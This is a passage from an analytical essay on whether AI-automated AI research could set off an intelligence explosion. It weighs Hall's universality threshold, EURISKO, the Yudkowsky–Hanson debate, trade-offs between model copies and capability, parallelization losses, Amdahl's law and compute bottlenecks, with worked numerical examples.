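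Self-improvement can also level off without any decline. An optimizing compiler translates code into machine instructions and makes the resulting program faster. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky considers such a compiler working on itself. Suppose it never has time to try every possible speedup, and the number it finds is proportional to its speed. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. The compiler gets faster, but it keeps looking for the same kinds of speedup. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that gets better at improving itself, and he knew of no working example in 2015.

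### Hall's threshold for unlimited improvement

Hall takes his central concept from the theory of computation, where a universal machine can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this level "universality".

An AI that matches humans may still be unable to start an intelligence explosion. If people eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI could keep building better ones. Hall also doesn't think that speed alone would help. He writes that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

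One argument against universality poses a particular problem for an AI that specialises in AI design. Any learner has to favour some kinds of explanation before it sees the evidence, and a stronger bias lets it learn faster. But a strong bias also makes it more likely to settle on an answer that no small change can improve, even though a very different answer would be better. A specialist might therefore make rapid progress within the current approach to AI and never find the next one. Past experience supported this argument. For half a century, researchers had built learning programs that stalled at a low level, and many called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

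Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible, because the scientific community seems to have it. Individual scientists forget things, cling to old theories and die, but the community has been replacing its theories for centuries, and Hall sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a community of scientists.

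Hall suggests that the average human mind may be just below the threshold for unlimited self-improvement. He says a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he thinks agrees with the fact that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. The match is loose, since fewer than one person in 200 scores that high on the usual scale, and Hall concedes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He also wonders whether a single brilliant AI, even without human limits on memory and lifespan, might become set in its ways. He concludes that self-improvement can continue without limit only once there is a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists.

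Hall puts the threshold above a single average person, and perhaps above a single scientist, but no member of the community has to be better than a human scientist. Yampolskiy reports a stronger claim than the one in Hall's 2007 analysis: that the process needs "hyperhuman" ability to start. That would create a catch-22, because the AI would already need the ability that self-improvement was supposed to give it.

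Hall's argument also leaves room for an explosion that starts below the threshold and later stops, because he asks what it takes to improve forever. In Burtsev's example, progress amplifies for about five years and then slows down. Hall's community also needs only a scientist's ability to learn and innovate, which is just part of human-level ability. He probably wouldn't accept a narrow specialist as a member, though, because he thinks a general ability to learn set modern humans apart from Neanderthals. He supposes that Neanderthals, whose tools hardly changed for 100,000 years, had more specialised minds. This is speculative, since nobody can examine those minds.

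The specialist part of AI research has turned out to be easier for machines than Hall assumed. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in developers' own tests, models by 2026 generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, though they still solved few complex debugging problems.

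### Choosing problems and judging results

The harder objection concerns the work before and after the coding. Somebody has to choose a problem, decide what would count as solving it and interpret the results. Researchers often call this skill "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues cite the lack of it as one reason a shortage of human labour could limit AI research.

Even stating the problem can take wide knowledge. Hall cites the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, who argued that a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to understand a description much simpler than the program it describes. The instruction "Make this program run in half the time" requires no such knowledge. "Make the assistant more useful to nurses" is just as short, but whoever turns it into code has to know what nurses do, what they already have and which mistakes would be dangerous.

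An AI that improves AI also has to judge whether each successor is better. Yampolskiy observes that improvement is easy to measure in an algorithm with one task, but hard to establish in general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

When good ideas are rare, even a fairly accurate test can pass more bad ideas than good ones. Suppose again that one proposal in 1,000 works, and that the test passes every proposal that works but also 1% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 proposals, about eleven will pass, and about ten of those will be worthless. Somebody has to identify the worthless ones before the lab builds its next model on them.

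New ideas may be harder still. Hall points out that major advances often come from people who go against their field's orthodoxy, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift. Early versions of many such ideas would fail a test that rewards small gains within the accepted approach.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help with ideas as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones. However, highly rated ideas may not produce good results, and another study found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI agents attempted complete research projects.

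Research taste may be a fairly narrow skill. A person can have superb judgement about training runs and terrible judgement about money, which suggests that research taste comes partly from practice with a particular kind of problem. But people already have general intelligence when they begin that practice, so their example can't show whether a machine could acquire research taste without it.

### EURISKO

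EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980, was the best-known early attempt to build a program that improved its own methods of discovery. It grew out of AM, his earlier program for exploring mathematics. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising topics and experiments and to rate its discoveries for usefulness and interest. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring "super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

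Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was ultimately limited because it could invent new mathematical concepts but couldn't discover powerful new heuristics (rules for guiding exploration) for the fields those concepts opened up.

Lenat's solution was to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore. EURISKO could apply its rules to other rules, including the rules for changing rules. For example, it began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Most of the conceptual work went into the language Lenat wrote the heuristics in. A random change to a rule in an ordinary programming language usually breaks it, so he needed a language in which a small change would usually produce another meaningful rule.

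EURISKO worked on number theory, circuit design and several other subjects, but its most famous success was in Traveller, a war game for which players design fleets of ships. In 1981 it easily won the Traveller tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States, according to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* (1984). Lenat, its inventor, had never played the game by hand. But Johnson adds that the program discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor", and Lenat also helped it prune its heuristics. Because of this help, the victory is poor evidence of what the program could have done alone. Fleet design is also unusually well suited to a computer, which can test a fleet by simulating battles.

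Lenat's program EURISKO could change its own rules, and some of these changes led to further improvements. But there were too few to keep the process going, and Lenat couldn't get it to improve further.

In their debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson drew different lessons from EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", by which he meant abstract knowledge of a problem's structure that makes whole ranges of solutions easy to find. For example, a person who learns calculus can solve many physics problems without trying every possible answer. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so it searched too slowly to find improvements that would help it find more. On this reading, full access to its own rules helped EURISKO little because it lacked the intelligence to use that access, and a more insightful program might not have stalled.

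Hanson defended Lenat's own explanation that AI researchers overrated architecture and that programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. Lenat spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. If he was right, redesigning a system would not be enough to set off an explosion, because the system would first need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world. Hanson also compared self-improving AI with the whole economy, where progress depends on many small insights from many people.

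Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's knowledge was mostly fake, because almost nothing meaningful would be left if someone replaced its English words with random symbols. Hanson answered that the same replacement would leave a person unable to hold a conversation, so it was a bad test of knowledge.

Later developments support parts of both views. Language models acquired broad knowledge by training on huge amounts of text. Lenat seems to have been right that knowledge mattered but wrong about how machines would get it, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that typing in facts would work. But human researchers made this advance, not a program that rewrote itself as a seed AI would, and the result was a broad system. This fits Hanson's side of the argument better than the idea of a narrow specialist.

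Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system should either "flatline or blow up", with EURISKO an example of the first, because only a very particular pattern of diminishing returns would keep its progress at a moderate pace. This may be true of a system that can make only one kind of improvement, but a system that can make several kinds can speed up for a while and then stall, even if its methods keep getting better at the part of the work they suit.

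### Growth spurts

This is the "growth spurt" of the earlier example, in which AI improved only one of two necessary processes. When the computing costs of the two processes add up, the general rule that Cunningham and colleagues give is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the process that it can. The inverse of efficiency is the computing power needed, so the formula adds the computing power that the two processes need.

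Suppose the process AI can improve initially takes 90% of the computing power. If overall efficiency is 1, then 1/A₁ is 0.1 and 1/A₂ is 0.9. The table shows the effect of making that process more and more efficient.

| Efficiency of the improvable process | Computing power needed | Overall efficiency | Improvable process's share of computing power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting level | 1.00 | 1.0 | 90% |
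| 3.4 times | 0.37 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 times | 0.19 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times | 0.11 | 9.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0% |

The share in the last column also determines how much the next improvement raises overall efficiency. At the start, making the process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. Once the process is 100 times as efficient, another 1% improvement adds only 0.08%.

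The acceleration ends long before overall efficiency reaches its limit of 10. Suppose that the direct feedback within the improvable process is 0.4, and that each 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up AI's work on the process by 1.2%. With s for the process's share of computing power, the condition for overall efficiency to accelerate by itself becomes:

0.4 + (1.2 × s) − (1 − s) > 1

The subtraction accounts for the share shrinking as the process improves. At the start, the left side is 1.38, so progress accelerates. It falls to 1 when the share reaches 73%, by which time overall efficiency has risen by a factor of only 2.7. That is slightly less than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate Cunningham and colleagues use. Efficiency would keep rising afterwards, but its growth rate would fall.

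A spurt can also end because a process nears its limit. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, even a perfect replacement can only double that speed. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

### Where each argument applies

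The argument that a narrow specialist would be enough applies to research with a fixed target and a reliable test that is easy to run. Faster kernels and cheaper inference are the clearest examples. An AI could beat human engineers at this work without much general intelligence. But some of these tasks have limited room for improvement, so a specialist that could do nothing else would probably cause a burst of progress that then stalled.

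The argument that AI research requires general intelligence applies to research in which choosing the goal is part of the work. Someone has to decide what a new model should be able to do, notice when a benchmark no longer measures that ability, and abandon an approach even though it still produces small gains. EURISKO's success in the war game Traveller is not evidence that a machine can do this, because the game's rules already defined winning.

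New architectures and training methods fall between the two. Developers can measure whether they work, but a full test requires an expensive training run, so an AI would have to rely on experiments with small models, which can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Some of the most valuable improvements may therefore hardly show up in small experiments, and an AI would need something like an experienced researcher's judgement to know which small-model results to trust.

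## Whether many weaker AI researchers and some humans are enough

A lab might not need an AI with an experienced researcher's judgement if it can run thousands of copies of a weaker one and leave the hardest decisions to people. How well this works depends first on how many weak researchers it takes to replace a strong one.

### The exchange rate between numbers and quality

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI research labour by multiplying quantity by quality:

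N = K × C^γ

N is the effective number of AI researchers. K is the computing power that runs them, which is proportional to the number of copies if every copy uses the same amount. C is the model's capability, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how much capability matters relative to the number of copies. If γ were 0, only the number of copies would matter. The higher γ is, the more copies of a weaker model it takes to replace one copy of a stronger model.

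Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many standard tests. They set C equal to e^ECI, so each extra point multiplies C by about 2.7, and a ten-point lead multiplies it by about 22,000. The scale is partly a convention, so this doesn't mean that the better model is 22,000 times as intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A chess program that improves steadily in Elo is improving exponentially in strength, and neither description is more correct. If Cunningham and colleagues had used 2^ECI instead, γ would be higher and the number of copies needed would be the same.

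They take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3. A model that scores ten points lower needs about 4.5 times as many copies to supply the same research labour if γ is 0.15 (e^1.5), and about 20 times as many if it is 0.3 (e^3). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By this formula, one copy of the newer model supplies as much research labour as about 11 to 120 copies of the older one.

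The range for γ is based on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which estimated that for most language tasks, a lab could train a model with a tenth of the compute and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. The model could use the extra compute to make many attempts or reason at greater length, for example. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute is associated with about 15 more ECI points. γ is therefore about 0.15 if making up a 15-point deficit takes 10 times as much compute per answer, and about 0.3 if it takes 100 times as much.

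Cunningham and colleagues warn that this calculation is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. A later comparison in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* fits the range. A model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger one on a set of hard science questions by generating 1.6 million tokens (units of text) instead of about 111,000. That is 14 times as many, though MIRI gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar trade-off between training and inference compute but takes it from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds little independent support.

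Exam questions are also very different from research. The ECI combines many abilities into one number, so two models with the same score can differ in the judgement that research requires. Because γ comes only from comparisons between models, it doesn't measure how many copies of a model would match a given number of human researchers.

### Problems that more attempts don't solve

If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. But if the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help. The formula with γ leaves this case out, because it implies that enough copies of any model can replace any other model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* limits the benefit of extra computing power to "tasks that models can solve at all".

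Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, the trade could replace only about a factor of ten in training compute, which corresponds to roughly 15 ECI points. The exceptions were tasks that depend on specific facts or skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. For tasks that break down into easier steps, they expected that it could replace a factor of about 100.

Using more computing power on each answer could replace the most training where a computer can easily check answers, as when a program has to pass automatic tests. In such cases, a lab might make up for 1,000 times less computing power in training by using a million times as much on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in this estimate because they had extended a trend to twice the range of their data. On some easier mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

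More attempts also stop helping when nobody can tell which one succeeded. AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, generated huge numbers of candidate solutions to coding problems. When it could submit only ten per problem, its success rate levelled off as the number of candidates grew, because it didn't always select the right ones. A lab that can afford only a few large training runs has a similar problem. Thousands of weak researchers can give it more proposals, but it still needs someone who can judge which ones are worth running.

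Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They mention this as a reason to think that gains in capability are worth more than the usual models assume. A higher γ, meaning that each point of capability is worth more copies, makes it harder for an explosion to start below human level but strengthens the feedback once AI does a large share of the work. If γ is 0.3 instead of 0.15, a model ten points weaker needs 20 times as many copies instead of 4.5 times, so weak AI contributes less. But a ten-point improvement then multiplies the effective AI workforce by 20 instead of 4.5.

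A lab can also get better AI researchers sooner by running fewer copies of a model and giving each more computing power. Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out that on some tasks, an existing model with enough computing power per answer might match one trained with 100 times as much compute, which is about the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This would be too expensive to offer to millions of customers, but an AI company could use it for its own research.

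### Losses from parallel work

There may already be enough computing power to run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

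The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models. If each copy were worth only a twentieth of a researcher, the range would fall to between 100,000 and 10 million. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to devote all this capacity to research. Even so, AI could supply far more labour than humans do, and the harder problem would be putting that labour to use.

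The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A second robot factory that copies the first doubles the number of robots produced, but a second research team that copies the first produces the same ideas again, which are worth almost nothing.

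Economists often represent the loss with an equation from Charles Jones:

pace of improvement = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research labour, A is the level of technology already reached, and β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much effort is lost when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, the speed of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers.

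Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and runs 40,000 copies of an AI, each of which does one twentieth as much work as a researcher. The copies add the labour of 2,000 researchers, which brings the total to the equivalent of 3,000. AI does two thirds of the work, so the lab has passed the crossover by Bostrom's measure. But if λ is 0.5, the lab progresses only about 1.7 times as fast as it would with the humans alone (the square root of 3). To progress ten times as fast as the humans alone, it would need 100 times their labour, or nearly 2 million copies.

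With no losses from parallel work, the 40,000 copies would make progress three times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that λ is 0.75, which would make progress 2.3 times as fast. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, and the lab in the example would move 4.7 times as fast. The value may be so high partly because the estimates use the number of people publishing in each field as a proxy for research labour. It is therefore still unclear how much AI research loses to parallel work.

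It may also grow with the workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI researchers might first do the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving those that are harder to share out. Trammell goes further, arguing that only so much research labour can be useful at any one time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Similarly, some calculations in an AI training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to learn from one another's results before they can plan the next step.

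Better tools can raise this limit. Trammell calls them "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, effective research labour is the smaller of the labour available and the amount these tools can put to use.

A limit of this kind would be especially bad for weak researchers. Suppose a lab's tools can coordinate at most 10,000 copies. If the lab runs a model ten ECI points weaker than the best one, and γ is 0.3, its 10,000 copies do the work of only 500 copies of the best model. The lab cannot make up the difference by running more copies.

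AI researchers would have some advantages over people in working together. New copies can start with everything the earlier ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time improvement in coordination. He also notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies.

However, copies of today's AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a serious weakness. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Bohr. If copies of a model estimate how useful an experiment will be, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 estimates is only as accurate as the average of about ten independent ones, and adding another million copies hardly helps. A few human researchers may therefore contribute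 more to a mixed team than their share of the labour suggests, because their mistakes are likely to be different. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

He distinguishes three possible outcomes once AI can do all AI research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, an explosion can proceed as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating.

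Hardly anyone has studied which outcome is likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

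### Work that only people can do

So far the calculations have assumed that AI can do every research task, only less well than a person. Suppose instead that it can do some tasks and not others. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the research as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. The table shows the overall speedup for different values of f and s.

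| Share of the work AI can do | AI's part 10 times as fast | AI's part 100 times as fast | AI's part takes no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI can do 80% of the work, research can become at most five times as fast, however many copies the lab runs. Most of that gain comes early. Research becomes 3.6 times as fast when AI's part is done 10 times as fast, and only 4.8 times as fast when AI's part is done 100 times as fast.

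The factor of five already allows for people moving to the tasks AI can't do, which they probably will. Imagine a lab whose researchers spend four days a week on coding and one on deciding what to try. If AI takes over the coding, they can spend all five days on decisions, and the lab gets through five times as many projects. The gain would be smaller if some of the researchers were poor at making these decisions.

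The lab can exceed the limit if it can use less human judgement per project. For example, it might run 100 rough experiments instead of having people think carefully about which one to run. In the most favourable case, 1% more coding would yield 0.8% more progress however scarce human judgement became, so 100 times as much coding would make progress 40 times as fast instead of 4.8 times. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies the strength of such bottlenecks as a main factor in how far AI can speed up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

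Hiring more people also raises the limit, but progress that depends on hiring isn't self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at leading AI labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

A stronger reply is that the share of work AI can do keeps rising. When that share goes from 80% to 90%, the limit doubles from 5 to 10, and at 95% it doubles again to 20. If AI became able to do half of the remaining human work each year, the limit would double every year, even though some work always remained for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds its model on this distinction between "efficiency", which is how much AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and "capability", which is the share of tasks it can do at all and always stays below 100%. In the table, efficiency increases to the right along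 each row, and capability increases down each column.

Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues that supports this reply. Davidson and colleagues found that if AI took over software and hardware research quickly enough, growth could in principle still become infinite in finite time, despite the tasks that were hard to automate.

But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, since AI will probably take over the work that is easiest to test first. Suppose AI takes one year to automate half of the remaining work, two years to automate half of what is then left, and four years to halve it again. The limit rises from 5 to 10 after one year, 20 after three and 40 after seven. That is an increase of about 5 a year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They also report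 that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Weak AI can also create work for people. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours. An AI can attempt it almost instantly, but a person needs an hour to check the result and has to redo the task when the AI fails. If the AI fails 30% of the time, the task still takes an average of four human hours, so people finish only 2.5 times as many tasks as they would without AI. If the failure rate falls to 5%, the average drops to 1.5 hours, and they finish 6.7 times as many. Running more copies of the weaker AI would not produce a similar gain unless the copies could also do the checking.

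### When the mixture could amplify itself

A mixed team has the best chance of amplifying its own progress if AI can do every task to some degree. According to the figures behind γ, a 1% gain in training efficiency improves AI as much as 1% to 2% more AI labour would. The loop gain also depends on AI's share of research effort and on the return to research, meaning how many per cent efficiency grows for each per cent growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 in their calibration. The loop gain is then:

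return to research × AI's share of research effort × AI labour gained per 1% of efficiency

In the lab with 1,000 people and 40,000 weak copies, each copy is worth only a twentieth of a researcher, but together the copies supply two thirds of the research effort. The loop gain is therefore between 0.67 and 1.33, so the team could be amplifying its progress. As the AI improves, its share of the effort rises, which raises the loop gain.

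Several things could change this range. If larger teams lost more to duplication than past ones did and the return fell to 0.75, the loop gain would be between 0.5 and 1. Labs also spend part of their budgets on computing power for experiments, which leaves a smaller share for AI. Improvements that make models cheaper to run would raise the range, because labs could run more copies in addition to the gains in quality. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware.

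If some tasks remain out of AI's reach, the team may get only a temporary acceleration, because further increases in AI labour speed up research less as AI gets faster. Suppose that AI can do 80% of the work and starts at the same pace as the people it replaces. At first, a 1% increase in AI labour speeds up research by 0.8%. Once AI works four times as fast, its part takes only half of the total time, and another 1% speeds up research by 0.5%. Even if a 1% gain in efficiency is worth 2% more AI labour, the loop gain has now dropped to 1. Research is only 2.5 times as fast as at the start, and algorithmic efficiency has only doubled. If a 1% gain in efficiency were worth 4% more AI labour, the amplification would still end when research was 3.75 times as fast as at the start.

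For the feedback loop to continue after that, AI has to take over more kinds of work. Once human tasks take up nearly all of a project's time, the pace of research doubles only when the human work per project halves. With a return to research of 1, the loop gain therefore stays above 1 only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets AI take over more than half of the work people still do. At the threefold annual progress that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. If AI takes over checking results and choosing among expensive training runs more slowly than that condition requires, human researchers still limit the pace of research, no matter how many copies of the AI the lab can run.

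## What could hold AI near or below human level for years

Several things besides a shortage of human judgement could keep AI moderately capable. Discoveries may get harder, chips may run short, or further training on the available data may bring little improvement. These problems would remain even if AI could do every research task as well as a person.

A constraint can delay an explosion by keeping the loop gain below 1, slow it once it has begun, or end it. A constraint that keeps AI below human level for many years must also hold back human researchers.

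### Ideas that get harder to find

In Charles Jones's equation, L is research labour, A is the level of technology, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues adapted the equation to AI in a 2026 working paper. They assume that AI can do research as well as people can, and they let A stand for its computational efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

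pace of improvement = constant × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if the exponent of A is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β. This means each gain in efficiency must add more useful labour than the growing difficulty of finding more gains takes away.

Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.5. A fixed human team then needs twice as long for each doubling of efficiency as for the one before. If AI does the research, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so progress still slows. If β is 0.4 and AI does the research, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency would in theory become infinite about 15 years after the start. But there would be just under six doublings in the first five years, compared with five at a constant pace.

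Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), don't find that progress accelerates without additional feedback. Past discoveries alone would not speed up a fixed human team enough for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, λ ÷ β in Jones's equation, to work out whether AI labour would make the difference. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort (both measured in logarithms). They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives the return of 1 used earlier. They also list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what each would imply if research effort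 triples every year. The last column gives the share of research effort that AI would have to supply for a loop gain of 1, on the favourable assumption that 1% more efficiency is worth 2% more AI labour.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | AI share needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | Not possible |
| First stage of training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 60% |
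| First stage of training, general estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 | 50% |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 44% |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 24% |

With the highest estimate, AI could start an explosion while people still did most of the research, but with the lowest, even full automation would not be enough. The comparison is rough, partly because the general estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and the figures for staff growth come from later years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that models like Davidson's are something of a lower bound, because they count only gains in efficiency, while AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

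Diminishing returns can therefore delay the onset of an explosion, perhaps forever. But efficiency has grown exponentially despite them, because labs kept adding people and chips. Suppose AI needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency to reach human level. If the return is 1 and research effort keeps tripling every year, human-led progress achieves this in a little over six years. If effort grows by only 20% a year, it takes 38 years. Diminishing returns would keep AI at the moderately capable stage for decades only if investment also slowed sharply.

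### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace the computing power that labs use for experiments, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Labour can make up for missing computing power without limit if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually stops extra labour from helping.

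The table shows the increase in research effort, calculated from the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use. The calculation assumes that a lab's computing power for experiments stays fixed and that labour and computing power start out equally important.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
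| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require direct feedback above 1. With feedback that strong, a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute one for the other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

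But researchers may need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models, and those models kept growing. A lab with ten times the computing power can't run more of these experiments if its largest model also takes ten times as much computing power to train. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimate differs from the one based on raw computing power because a unit of computing power got cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

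The data can't settle which approach is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing power at every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second approach depends on how that number changes. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The two estimates may rest on different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would also do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

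The higher estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price another way, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. They nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

Even if σ is low, AI could get around the shortage by learning more from each experiment. If a lab can predict a frontier model's behaviour from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do 1,000 times as many tests with the same compute. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at these predictions would have the same effect as a growing supply of experiments.

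The supply of chips is growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of experiments would tie AI progress to that growth, which is fast enough to bring large changes within a few years. For the shortage to keep AI below human level much longer, the growth in chips would have to slow. It might, since even a rich economy can't increase its spending on data centres severalfold every year for long. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

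*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, and examines only when AI labour can replace human labour. Its conditions for an explosion could therefore be met even if a lack of chips prevented one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

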